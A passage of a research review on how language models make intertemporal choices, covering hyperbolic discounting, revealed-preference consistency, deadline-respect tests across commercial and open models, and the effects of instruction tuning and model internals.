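All these changes are statistically significant except the 22-point rise in human-like preferences among larger models. The split between preferences and beliefs makes sense if greater capability helps mainly on questions with a correct answer, such as the coin question. The split also fits the direction of the trend in Mazeika and colleagues' experiment. But only one of the six preference questions concerns time, so we can't tell from the combined figures whether reversals became more common as models improved. Six questions is also a small number for estimating preferences in general.

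The size comparison is uncertain too, because the companies keep most of these models' sizes secret. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but GPT-4o has the higher MMLU score (88.7 against 86.5), so ranking the two by score would reverse their order.

### A broader test with no general trend

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hyperbolic discounting. It used 1,000 tests per bias, five for each of 200 management scenarios. Each test compared a model's answers to two versions of a decision and gave a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. The models could reason freely before they chose, unlike those in Mazeika and colleagues' usual procedure.

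The average score for hyperbolic discounting was 0.24, the tenth highest of the 30 biases. Its relationship with size differed from one model family to another:

| Family, from smaller to larger | Hyperbolic discounting score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2: 1B, 3B, 8B, 70B, 405B | 0.00, 0.14, 0.11, 0.41, 0.38 |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | 0.03, 0.22 |
| Mistral Small, Mistral Large | 0.23, 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.29, 0.15 |
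| Gemma 2: 9B, 27B | 0.35, 0.18 |
| WizardLM-2: 7B, 8x22B | 0.26, 0.02 |

The score rose with size in two families, fell in three and stayed about the same in one. Phi-3.5, a small model, had the highest score, 0.80, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4o. The smallest Llama model scored zero, but it failed to pick an option in a third of all the study's tests, so its score is not a sign of rationality. Across all 30 biases, Malberg and colleagues found no clear relationship between bias and either size or general capability.

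These scores suggest that the trend Mazeika and colleagues found may depend on which model families a study includes, but they can't directly refute it because they don't measure the fit of a discount curve. Llama and Qwen models make up 23 of the 33 models that Mazeika and colleagues list for most of their experiments, and Malberg and colleagues' scores rose most clearly in the Llama family. Fitting a separate trend for each family would show whether the other families follow the same pattern.

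### Why a model might discount hyperbolically

The simplest explanation is imitation. Language models learn from text in which people make impatient choices and researchers describe those choices. A better model predicts such text more accurately, so its answers should move closer to the human pattern. The results from Mazeika and colleagues fit this prediction, and so do the three large models that reversed their preference on a textbook question. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the preferences of more capable models are more alike, and they suspect overlapping training data is the cause.

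An experiment on risk supports the same conclusion. Bini and colleagues gave models a summary of how people misjudge gambles and told them to avoid those mistakes. Rational answers fell by 29 percentage points and human-like answers rose by 20, as we would expect if text about a bias prompts the model to reproduce it. Imitation should also bring models' discount rates closer to people's, but the recent models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested on Kirby's questionnaire were five to eight times as patient as the human controls.

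A model might instead answer as it expects a typical user would. If so, its choices should change with the person the prompt describes, and a more capable model should follow the description more closely. Bini and colleagues' role prompts had little effect. Telling models to think as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers on the preference questions by about four percentage points, and telling them to think as an ordinary retail investor lowered it by about the same amount. This is a weak test for time preference, because the "rational investor" prompt referred to expected utility, a theory of choice under risk that does not specify how to discount.

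Even a rational chooser can discount hyperbolically if it doubts that a payment will arrive. Suppose half of all payers never default, the other half each have a 50% chance of defaulting every month, and the chooser can't tell which kind made the offer. The chance of payment is 75% after one month, 62.5% after two and just over 50% after a year. It falls mostly in the early months because the unreliable payers soon default. If the possible default rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of payment after a delay D is exactly 1/(1 + kD), which is the hyperbolic discounting formula.

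Such a chooser could reverse its choice on the $100-or-$110 question without abandoning a plan. An offer that still stands after 30 days probably comes from a reliable payer, so waiting one more day for the $110 is safer than it looked at the start. If this explanation is right, the hyperbola should flatten when the prompt guarantees payment, and better models should respond more to the guarantee. The explanation doesn't predict a particular trend when the prompt leaves the risk unstated, since a better model might account for the risk more often or might treat the offer as honest.

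In people, the difficulty of the calculation accounts for more of the pattern than payment risk does. The shrinking sums that Enke and colleagues used involved no wait, and so no risk of default during one, but the decline in measured impatience was still 86% as strong as with delayed payments. People who were unsure of their answers, or who answered the same question differently the second time, also discounted more hyperbolically. The researchers then made the task harder for some participants by writing amounts or dates as arithmetic problems, such as (4×8/2) + (8×9/2) − 12 for $40, and setting a 25-second limit. These participants became less sure and less consistent, and their choices became more hyperbolic.

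If the same mechanism were at work in language models, the pattern should weaken as models get better at arithmetic. Mazeika and colleagues found that it grew stronger with capability, which counts against random miscalculation as the main cause. But models may still be making a systematic error. A model that must reply with a single letter has no room to work out compound interest, so it may use a shortcut and add a fixed amount for each month. Better models would apply this shortcut more consistently, and so fit the hyperbola more closely, until they became good enough to compound the interest. Giving models Enke and colleagues' shrinking sums would test this, because any hyperbola in the answers would have to come from the calculation.

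There is some evidence that later models compound interest, which is the exponential pattern. The models listed in the three comparisons all date from 2024 or earlier, and none is reasoning-trained. Erdem and Ashok's 2025 survey included the reasoning-trained models o1 and o3-mini from OpenAI and DeepSeek R1. Its median ten-year answer was $259, which matches compound interest at 10%. Simple interest at the same rate would have given $200.

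## Consistency of choices across model generations

If recent models value delayed money by compounding interest at a fixed rate, their choices between different offers should be consistent, meaning that a single preference could explain all of them. Someone who chooses $100 now over $110 in a year, but also chooses $105 in a year over $100 now, is inconsistent, assuming they prefer more money to less.

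Newer models choose more consistently than older ones, at least in simple questions about money. It is less clear whether this is due to their size or to some other difference, and whether the consistency reflects a preference about the future or a rule for comparing interest rates.

### A test that accepts any preference

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied an economic test of consistency that assumes no particular discounting formula to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. In each of 25 tasks, the model divided 100 points between a reward today and a reward in one month. The exchange rates varied, so a point was worth more today in some tasks and more in one month in others. The researchers then checked whether any single preference could have produced all the answers.

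Suppose a model has 100 points to split between money today and money next month. In the first task, each point buys $1 today or $2 next month, and the model spends 80 points on today and 20 on next month, so it gets $80 today and $40 next month. In the second task, each point buys $2 today or $1 next month, and the model spends 20 points on today and 80 on next month, so it gets $40 today and $80 next month. These choices are inconsistent because in each task the model could have bought the other task's bundle for 80 points and had 20 left over. The first choice therefore implies that it prefers the first bundle, and the second choice implies the opposite.

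The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out such contradictions, including ones that run through a chain of choices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of budget choices satisfies the axiom exactly when a preference that always favours more over less could explain it.

Chen and colleagues scored each set of 25 answers by how far they would have to shrink the budgets before the contradictions disappeared. In the example above, a cut of 20% is enough, so the score is 0.80. A set with no contradictions scores 1.

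GPT-3.5 had an average consistency score of 0.997 in choices between today and next month, and 89 of its 100 sets of choices had no contradictions. People from a representative US sample averaged 0.985 on the same tasks. The test is hard to pass by luck, since 99.9% of simulated choosers who divided their points at random contradicted themselves at least once.

But a perfect score doesn't require much thought about the future, since a chooser that spent 50 points on each date whatever the exchange rates would also score 1. GPT-3.5 responded somewhat to the rates. Chen and colleagues estimated from its answers that it would spend about 64 of its 100 points on next month when a point bought twice as much then. The human participants' answers imply that they would spend nearly all their points on the date when a point bought more. The estimates also suggest that GPT-3.5 was slightly more patient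 than people, with a monthly discount factor of about 0.98 against 0.95.

### The same model in other formats

These results are hard to reconcile with GPT-3.5's choices between sooner and later payments. Goli and Singh found that it chose by date and ignored the interest rate, and in Ross and colleagues' experiment it failed basic checks on how it valued delayed money. The test format may explain the difference, because Chen and colleagues found that small changes to their own test made the model's choices inconsistent.

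One variation gave the exchange rates as the number of points that one unit of reward costs, instead of the number of units that one point buys, without changing the available bundles. Another replaced the free division of points with a list of 11 options. The table shows the results for choices between today and next month. The last column gives the correlation between the relative price of the two rewards and the relative amounts that the model bought, where −1 means that it always bought relatively more of a reward as its price fell.

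| Format | Average score | Sets scoring below 0.9 | Response to price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units per point | 0.997 | not given | −0.966 |
| Points per unit | 0.884 | 48% | −0.116 |
| List of 11 options | 0.908 | 32% | −0.497 |

People also became less consistent in the new formats, but less so than the model. Raising the model's temperature left the scores about the same among valid answers, so random variation in its output did not cause the drop.

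Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split" when the price format was unfamiliar and "all or nothing" when it was given a list. This can explain only part of its inconsistency, because a model that split its points equally every time would have had a perfect score. GPT-3.5 must have switched between rules or misread some of the prices. A model that read "two points per dollar" as "two dollars per point" would put most of its points on the more expensive date, which is the mistake in the example above.

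*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly describes the results of such tests as sensitive to the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices. A high score in one format is therefore weak evidence about performance in another. To compare generations of models, researchers have to give all of them the same questions.

### Sixteen models on one patience test

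*EconEvals* asks 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger amount, X, after one month, six months, one year or five years. It repeats the test 20 times and reverses the order of the options in half of the repetitions.

They then looked for the interest rate that best explained each model's choices. With continuous compounding at rate r, a chooser should be indifferent between $100 now and

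X = 100 × e^(r × D)

where D is the delay in years. At 5% a year, the switching point is $100.42 for a delay of one month, $105.13 for one year and $128.40 for five years. A model that applies this rate should take the $100 when the five-year offer is $125 and wait when it is $130.

The reliability score measures how consistent a model's choices are. A model that takes $100 now over $135 in five years, but waits five years for $125, lowers its score because no interest rate explains both choices. Reversing the options exposes order bias, because any interest rate correctly predicts only half the choices of a model that always picks the first option.

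Unreliable choices could also come from bad arithmetic. A separate competency test checks for this by replacing the open trade-off with a single stated objective, so that each question has a correct answer. For example, if the objective is to have as much money as possible in five years and savings earn 5% a year, $100 now grows to about $128, so it is better than $125 in five years but worse than $130. If a model answers these questions correctly and still chooses unreliably when the objective is left open, it can do the arithmetic but has no settled way to make the trade-off.

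A model can reason well and still choose in ways that reveal no stable preference, because an open question has no correct answer to work out. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) makes this argument about delegated decisions in general. When two goals conflict, analysis alone doesn't settle how much of one to give up for the other.

### What the rise in reliability shows

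Fifteen of the 16 models in *EconEvals* had a reliability score of at least 0.80, all except Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. Reliability rose with release date, which accounted for about half of the variation between models (R² = 0.52). This is the best evidence that newer models make more consistent choices, because every model faced the same offers.

With only 16 data points, one unusually low score from an early model can account for much of the trend, and Gemini 1.5 Pro is both early and low. Without it, the trend might be noticeably weaker or might hardly change, and the R² of 0.52 doesn't show which. The models are also not independent, because several come from the same few companies and successive versions share data and methods.

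Comparing models by release date also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because other things that change between generations, such as data and training methods, could make choices more reliable too. Better arithmetic alone would make choices on the five-year offers more consistent, since a model that estimates compound interest roughly may get a figure above $128.40 in one repetition and below it in the next.

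Nor is reliability patience. A model that demands 100% interest and one that demands 2% can both be perfectly reliable.

A model's patience can affect how consistent its choices look. Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. Each model ranked the investments fairly consistently, but the strength of its preference shifted with irrelevant details, such as the addition of a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the others. These shifts changed the model's choice only when it was close to indifferent. If the same is true of choices about time, a model will look less reliable when many of the offers are near the point where it is indifferent between the earlier and later rewards. A model so patient that it always chooses the later reward will look perfectly reliable, because none of the offers are near that point.

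### Evidence from models of different sizes

There is little evidence from models of different sizes within one family. On Kirby's questionnaire, Rios-Sialer and colleagues report a consistency score of 89% for Qwen3-4B and 93% for Qwen3-8B. Claude and Gemini also scored 93%, and Kirby's human controls averaged 96%. The questionnaire has 27 questions, so the two Qwen models differ by only one answer, with 24 and 25 answers fitting the best k. Changing the persona had an equally large effect: each model gave one fewer consistent answer when the prompt described a long-term heroin user.

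*Sparks of Rationality* found a more striking difference between models of the same two sizes. The researchers estimated how likely each model was to wait when offered various premiums for various delays. The larger model needed more compensation for a longer delay, as expected, while the smaller one needed less. However, the larger model hardly discounted at all over short delays.

The smaller model's choices meet the definition of consistency used here, since a preference for delay could explain them. But a mistake is more likely, as with the discount factors above 1. If so, the larger model's improvement may reflect better understanding. Either way, two models are too few to establish a trend with size.

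### Whether the implied rate falls with delay

Calculating a separate interest rate for each of the four delays in the patience test can also show the shape of the discount curve. A rate that falls as the delay grows would fit the hyperbolic pattern that Mazeika and colleagues associate with more capable models.

However, the rate can also fall for a simpler reason, which has the largest effect when the delay is one month. At 5% a year, waiting a month for $100 is worth only 42 cents. An adviser might reasonably think that no user would bother to wait for so little, and so ask for an extra dollar whatever the delay. The table shows the annual rates that three imaginary choosers would appear to have.

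| Delay | 5% a year | 5% a year plus $1 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.3 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.0% | 16.9% | 29.6% |
| 6 months | 5.0% | 6.9% | 28.0% |
| 1 year | 5.0% | 5.9% | 26.2% |
| 5 years | 5.0% | 5.2% | 18.3% |

The extra dollar more than triples the apparent rate at one month and barely affects it at five years. The hyperbolic chooser's rate falls slowly at first, with most of the decline after the first year. A high rate at one month followed by nearly constant rates at longer delays would therefore be poor evidence of hyperbolic discounting.

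It would not rule out present bias. A beta-delta chooser with a β of 0.99 would have almost exactly the rates in the middle column, because a one-off 1% penalty on a $100 reward is about $1. To distinguish this penalty from a fixed $1 charge for the trouble of waiting, a researcher could multiply the amounts by 100. The penalty would then grow to about $100, while the fixed charge would be too small to matter after rounding.

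### A stable preference or a learned financial rule

A model that chooses for a user can apply the standard personal finance rule of comparing the return on waiting with a market interest rate. If it applied this rule without error, it would be perfectly reliable even with no view about how much the future matters. Newer models may have become more reliable simply by learning the rule better or applying it more often.

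We can't tell from choices alone whether a model is following this rule. In the general rule that Tannira and Bettencourt derive, the decision depends only on the difference between the reward's growth rate and the discount rate, so raising both by the same amount doesn't change it. The discount rate is itself a sum that can include the risk of losing the reward, depreciation and growth in the surrounding economy. A switch at 5% could reflect a 5% return on savings, or a 3% return plus a 2% chance each year that the payment never arrives.

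A rule of this kind counts as a preference in the sense used in revealed preference economics, where a preference is any stable ranking that explains the choices, wherever the ranking came from. Buchanan and Foster take this approach to risk. They measure a model's attitude to risk when its instructions don't specify one, and ask whether that attitude is stable enough to count as a preference. They also trained an open model to have risk attitudes they had chosen in advance, and its later choices closely matched those targets. A preference in this sense can therefore come entirely from training, and it still counts as a preference because people learn many of theirs too.

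In everyday use, a time preference concerns the outcomes themselves. Someone who cares about the future will usually show it in decisions about health and their children's education as well as savings. A rule about interest rates does not apply as broadly. For example, it cannot be used to decide whether a user should accept one day of pain now to avoid three days of pain in ten years, because pain cannot be invested to earn interest.

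Researchers could use this difference as a test by giving the same models choices about outcomes that users can't trade, such as pain, with the same delays and ratios as the money questions. If a model's implied discount rate and reliability were similar in both, a general attitude to delay would be the simpler explanation. If its answers about pain were erratic or implied a very different rate, its consistency about money would probably come from the financial rule. Even a model with a real time preference would probably show some difference, since people also discount different goods at different rates.

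Changing the interest rate in the prompt would be less informative. If the user's bank pays 12% instead of 5%, a model that follows the rule should require a larger payment for waiting, but so should a model that gives great weight to the user's future, because the user would end up with more money by taking the $100 and saving it. A better variation would rule out using the bank, for instance by saying that the user can't borrow or save and has rent to pay tomorrow. A model that still compared the offer with a 5% return would be applying the rule where it no longer helps the user.

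Until someone runs such tests, the reliability scores are best taken as evidence about how models will handle a user's money. Whether a model's choices come from a preference or a rule matters little for that purpose, because either would predict the next choice between $100 now and $130 in five years. The distinction matters for predictions about other outcomes, where a rule learned from personal finance may not apply.

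## Whether models respect a stated deadline

When only one payment can arrive before a stated deadline, a model should choose it regardless of any time preference or financial rule. Several large commercial models nearly always do and most small open models don't, but it is less clear how the successful models arrive at that choice.

### The investment test

Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger payment of $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Nine in ten prompts also included a time horizon, from one month to 50 years. In the paper's sample prompt, they instructed the model to select the option that "provides the greatest benefit for this time horizon".

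The researchers combined ten horizon settings (including one with no horizon) with the three amounts, both orders of the options, two label styles (a/b and x/y) and eight framings. The framings varied who was choosing, such as the head of a household or a committee, and how the model should explain itself. This gives 960 prompts per model, or 96 for each horizon setting. The 30 entries cover 27 distinct models, because three small Qwen3 models were tested with thinking mode both on and off. Nine are commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the rest are open models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters.

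Only the horizons of one, two and five years count towards the score, because at these only the $20,000 arrives in time and neither option repeats the stated number. At six months and ten years, the horizon is the same as the date of one of the options, so a model can answer correctly by matching the numbers. At one and three months neither payment arrives in time, while at 20 and 50 years both do and the later one is far larger.

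These horizons rule out exact matching, but a model could still pick the payment with the nearest date. A five-year horizon is 4.5 years from the early payment at six months and five years from the late one at ten years, so a model using this rule would also score 100%. Rios-Sialer and colleagues acknowledge that, at the dates they used, this rule gives the same answers as choosing the payment that meets the deadline. Horizons of six to nine years would separate the two rules, because the nearest payment would arrive too late. The test can catch a model that compares dates by ratio. Five years is ten times six months but only half of ten years, so that model would choose the late payment and get the five-year prompts wrong.

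### Which models passed

Deadline coherence is the share of correct choices at those three horizons. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100%. GPT-5.4 made about four mistakes in 288 prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 scored at least 95%. No open model reached 95%, and most with about four billion parameters or fewer scored below 50%.

The table shows how often four of the models chose the late payment. Qwen3-4B ran with thinking mode off.

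| Stated horizon | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 42% | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 months | 34% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 months | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 years | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

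Qwen3-4B scored 24%, well below the 50% expected by chance. From six months upwards, it chose the late payment more often as the horizon grew, so the horizon did affect its choices. But it didn't treat the horizon as a limit, since with a five-year horizon it nearly always chose money that would arrive five years too late.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 scored about 50%, but it was no better at reasoning about the deadline. It almost always chose the option listed first, which is correct half of the time. At each horizon, the prompts form 48 pairs that differ only in the order of the options. Swapping the order changed the model's answer in all 48 pairs at two years, and in about 45 at both one year and five years. The size of the late payment and the style of label made almost no difference.

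Most models scored higher when the prompt described a committee or drew attention to the trade-off than when it presented the decision as a personal choice or used the plain wording.

### Whether the Claude models use a ten-year cutoff

Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models pass by following a fixed rule of taking the early payment whenever the horizon is under ten years. All three models chose the late payment at most 3% of the time when the horizon was under ten years and about 99% of the time when it was ten years.

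A model that correctly checks which payments arrive in time would also show this jump at ten years, because that is when the late payment always arrived.

The paper's other evidence is that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 become sensitive to the order of the options at horizons of 20 and 50 years, while Opus 4.7 does not. A model that takes the late payment at any horizon of ten years or more should not be sensitive to order at 20 or 50. A model with a rule only for horizons under ten years could be, but so could a model that checks which payments arrive in time, because both payments do at these longer horizons. Since the horizon rules out neither option, the two smaller models seem to choose as they do when the prompt gives no horizon, largely by order.

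Neither explanation accounts for how Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 answered at exactly ten years. Both payments arrive in time there too, yet the two models chose the later one almost every time, most likely because its date matches the horizon in the prompt. GPT-5.4 shows a milder form of this pattern. It chose the later payment in every prompt at ten years but in only 82% at 50 years, where swapping the order of the options changed its answer in about a quarter of pairs. Even models that pass the test therefore seem to match dates to some extent, although this doesn't prove that they rely on matching at one to five years.

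Two further tests would separate the explanations. The table shows what each rule would choose.

| Late payment arrives in | Stated horizon | Arrives in time | Ten-year cutoff | Nearest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1, 2 or 5 years | early | early | early |
| 10 years | 10 years | late | late | late |
| 10 years | 8 years (not tested) | early | early | late |
| 7 years (not tested) | 8 years | late | early | late |

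The first two rows come from the existing test, and all three rules give the same answer for each. Only a model that checks which payments arrive by the deadline would choose the early payment in the third row and the late one in the fourth.

### Whether a horizon makes later money worthless

The scoring assumes that money arriving after the horizon has no value. Rios-Sialer and colleagues define a time horizon as the moment when the chooser judges the outcomes, and call it incoherent to pick an option that can't have an effect by then. This is a natural reading of the prompt, since investors often use "time horizon" for the date when they will need their money. But the sample prompt doesn't state that the household must spend the money by then or would lose a later payment.

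At an interest rate of 8%, a promise of $100,000 due ten years from the start would be worth about $54,000 after two years, and the household might be able to sell it or borrow against it. The $20,000, invested at the same rate from the day it arrived, would have grown to about $22,400. A model maximizing the household's wealth after two years could therefore reasonably choose the late payment. It would make the same choice for a deadline of one year or five, because at a constant interest rate the late payment is worth more at every date.

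This reading can't explain Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's answers, because the meaning of "horizon" doesn't depend on which option comes first. It might explain some of Qwen3-4B's answers. At five years, that model gave the same answer in both orders in 83% of pairs, and that answer was nearly always the late payment. At one year, it gave the same answer in only 23% of pairs, so most of its errors there came from something else.

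Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 seem to interpret the horizon roughly as the researchers did. However, they also took the $20,000 every time at horizons of one and three months, when neither payment arrives in time and the scoring rule favors neither. They may treat a short horizon as a general request for money soon. A prompt in which the household forfeits any payment due after two years would remove the ambiguity and show how much of the small models' failure is due to the wording.

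### What models choose when there is no deadline

When the prompt states no horizon, the choices show what a model does by default. The table gives the share of prompts in which each model chose the late payment.

| Model | Early payment listed first | Late payment listed first | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | 94% |
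| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% | 55% |

Sonnet 4.6 chose whichever payment came second in almost 90% of prompts, so its nearly even split between the two (55%) is an order effect. Haiku 4.5 did much the same. The other four models chose the late payment in either order.

Strongly favoring the late payment is weak evidence of patience, because waiting is very attractive in this test. The $20,000 would have to grow by 18.5% a year to match even the smallest late payment, $100,000, and by 40% a year to match $500,000. A model that compared the offers with an ordinary market interest rate would always wait. Both Qwen models chose the late payment at least 94% of the time at every amount, so we can't tell from this test where they would switch to the early payment.

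GPT-5.4 responded most to the size of the late payment. It chose a late payment of $100,000 in 62.5% of prompts, and one of $300,000 or $500,000 in all of them. For Opus 4.7, the share rose from 81% to 100%. We would expect this of a model that weighs money against delay and is close to its switching point at $100,000.

The order effects in these two models support this interpretation, because Buchanan and Foster found that such details change a choice only when a model is close to indifferent. GPT-5.4 never chose the early payment at the two higher amounts, so its order effect must come entirely from the $100,000 prompts. Judging by the percentages, it chose the $100,000 in about three-quarters of the prompts that listed it second and half of those that listed it first.

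Near-indifference is a less convincing explanation for Sonnet 4.6. Of the prompts where the late payment came first, a third offered $500,000 for waiting, but the model chose the late payment in only 17% of all prompts with that order. It therefore turned down $500,000 at least about half the time. Near-indifference would explain this only if the model were nearly indifferent between $20,000 and any late payment from $100,000 to $500,000, so a habit of picking the second option is more likely.

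Whether a model respects a deadline has little to do with whether it chooses by position when there is none. Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% when a deadline ruled out one of the options, but chose mostly by position when nothing did. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had a stable default without a deadline, but its choices followed the order of the options when there was one. A test of deadline coherence alone would therefore rank Sonnet 4.6 higher, while a test of stable defaults alone would rank it lower.

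### What the results can show about scale

The gap between the commercial models and the small open ones is large, but the two groups also differ in training data, assistant training and amount of reasoning training. The paper's sizes for the commercial models are rough guesses that the researchers used only to order the models in charts.

Comparisons between models from the same company are somewhat more informative. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini scored at least 95%, but the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano did not. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored at least 95%, but the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. This suggests that size helps, although the companies may also train their smaller models differently. However, all three Claude models scored at least 95%, including the smallest, Haiku 4.5.

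The open models offer a cleaner test because the panel includes six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and six of Qwen3.5. The paper's key findings don't include a trend in either family, but Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 show how differently two models of the same size can behave.

A smaller study also found no relationship with size. Marín (2025), in *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs*, asked open models with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters whether a deadline had already passed. In one question, a chemical spill required a response within 20 minutes and the alert had gone out 25 minutes earlier. Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and two 7-billion-parameter models answered every question correctly, while another 7-billion-parameter model scored 0%. When Marín changed the format of the prompt, the three perfect scores fell by 25 to 62.5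 percentage points.

The study is weak evidence because it used only eight scenarios, so one answer changes a score by 12.5 points. Some scores also look wrong, because two models reportedly answered "yes" to every question and scored 0%, although "yes" was correct for half of them.

### Inside the Qwen models

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for where the horizon affects the decision inside nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Using activation patching, they ran a model on two prompts that led to different answers, copied the internal signals at one layer from one run into the other, and measured how far this moved the answer.

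The decision formed at about the same relative depth in every model. Copying the main signal passed between layers restored half of the difference between the two answers at 65% to 70% of the way through the network, and all of it by 80%. The attention components, which bring in information from earlier in the prompt, mattered most at 60% to 70%. Their largest effect fell from about 0.9 of the difference in models with up to 1.7 billion parameters to between 0.18 and 0.30 in those with four billion or more. The researchers conclude that larger models spread the work over more components.

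That fall with model size is uncertain because the smallest models may barely distinguish the two prompts. The method divides by the difference between the two answers, so a tiny difference can produce a large and unstable figure. The researchers advise caution about how large the effects are in these models, but are more confident about where they occur.

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 gave nearly the same patching results but failed the investment test in different ways, so a similar internal layout doesn't imply similar behaviour. In the researchers' most detailed example, adding an eight-month horizon changed the choice of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 from $500,000 in ten years to $20,000 in six months. This correct answer may have come from the order of the options, because the prompt listed the $20,000 first and the model nearly always picked the first option with a one-year horizon.

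*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* extends the evidence from model internals to Qwen3-32B. Strengthening or weakening an internal signal for short-term or long-term answers moved the model's switching point between sooner and later payments in both directions. The signal can therefore influence choices about money, but the result does not show whether a larger model uses a stated deadline better.

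### Deadlines in more realistic tasks

In the investment test, the horizon is the only personal circumstance that should decide the answer, but a financial adviser has to notice it among many others. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) had GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4 recommend portfolios for 1,000 invented clients whose age, income, risk tolerance and investment timeline varied almost independently. They then trained simpler statistical models to predict the recommendations and measured which client details mattered most.

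In most of the models, the clients' own description of their risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. Their timeline had much less influence, except in the full-sized GPT-5.4, which drew on a wider range of details. GPT-5.4 Mini therefore passes the investment test but gives the timeline little weight when other facts could also affect its advice. This doesn't show that the advice was wrong, because no single portfolio is correct for a client.

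An agent may also have to keep track of a deadline while it works. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of AI agents negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes, on a simulated clock that deducted time for each word. GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when it was told only the total time at the start, and in 32% when it was reminded of the remaining time at every turn. When the limit was a number of turns instead, it reached a deal about 99% of the time. The model could evidently negotiate well enough to reach a deal, but it adapted poorly to a clock it couldn't see. This problem doesn't arise when the prompt gives every date.

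## What instruction tuning changes

Nearly all the models in these studies are instruction-tuned, so their choices combine what they learned from predicting text with what their developers trained into them afterwards. To separate the two, researchers have to compare a tuned model with its base model. They have done this for choices about risk, and found that instruction tuning makes those choices more coherent and often more cautious. There is little direct evidence for choices about time, and the evidence about risk is a poor substitute.

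### What a base model's choice expresses

When a base model is asked to choose between a sooner and a later reward, it predicts how the text will continue. If it gives the later reward a probability of 60%, it is estimating how likely the document's writer is to put that answer next. The prompt often doesn't show who the writer is, who could be a participant in an experiment, an economist working through an example or someone joking on a forum.

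Suppose a prompt fits two kinds of writer equally well. One would give up $100 today for $110 in a year, and the other would want at least $300. For any offer between those amounts, a good base model gives waiting a probability of about 50%. A researcher who fitted a single discount rate to these answers would get an intermediate rate and conclude that the choices were indecisive, although both kinds of writer are consistent and neither has that rate.

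Instruction tuning trains the model to continue the text as one kind of speaker, a helpful assistant, so its answers should look more like those of a single chooser. But they may still be forecasts about other people. For example, in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, a chatbot said it had estimated a common discount rate and cited the economist David Laibson's work on hyperbolic discounting to explain its answer.

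The switch to the assistant's turn may affect how a model internally represents short-term and long-term choices. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared the internal states that led to each kind of choice. The two groups overlapped heavily at the marker that ends the user's message, but separated cleanly three tokens later, at the word that names the assistant as the next speaker. However, these are also the last tokens before the answer, so any model must have settled on one by then. Repeating the measurement in a base model would show whether the assistant's role contributes to the separation.

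### Separating training from format

Researchers usually read a base model's preference from the probabilities of the two answers. The model gives each possible next token a score, and if the scores for the answers are a and b, the probability of the first is

P = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Buchanan and Foster point out that economists use the same formula for a person who usually chooses the better option but sometimes errs at random. The difference between the scores then measures how much more the chooser values one option. This interpretation assumes a single chooser, which a base model may not have. The scores also reflect things unrelated to value, such as how often "A" follows a question of that form.

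Even in an instruction-tuned model, answer probabilities can give very different results from other measurements. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, gave Llama 3 70B Instruct the problems from two large sets of human sooner-or-later choices. The model's answer probabilities explained only 4% and 3% of the variation in what people chose. A regression on its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each problem inside the model, explained 67% and 98%. The researchers fitted the regression to the human choices, which gave it an advantage, but the model evidently still held a good deal of information relevant to those choices that its answers did not reflect.

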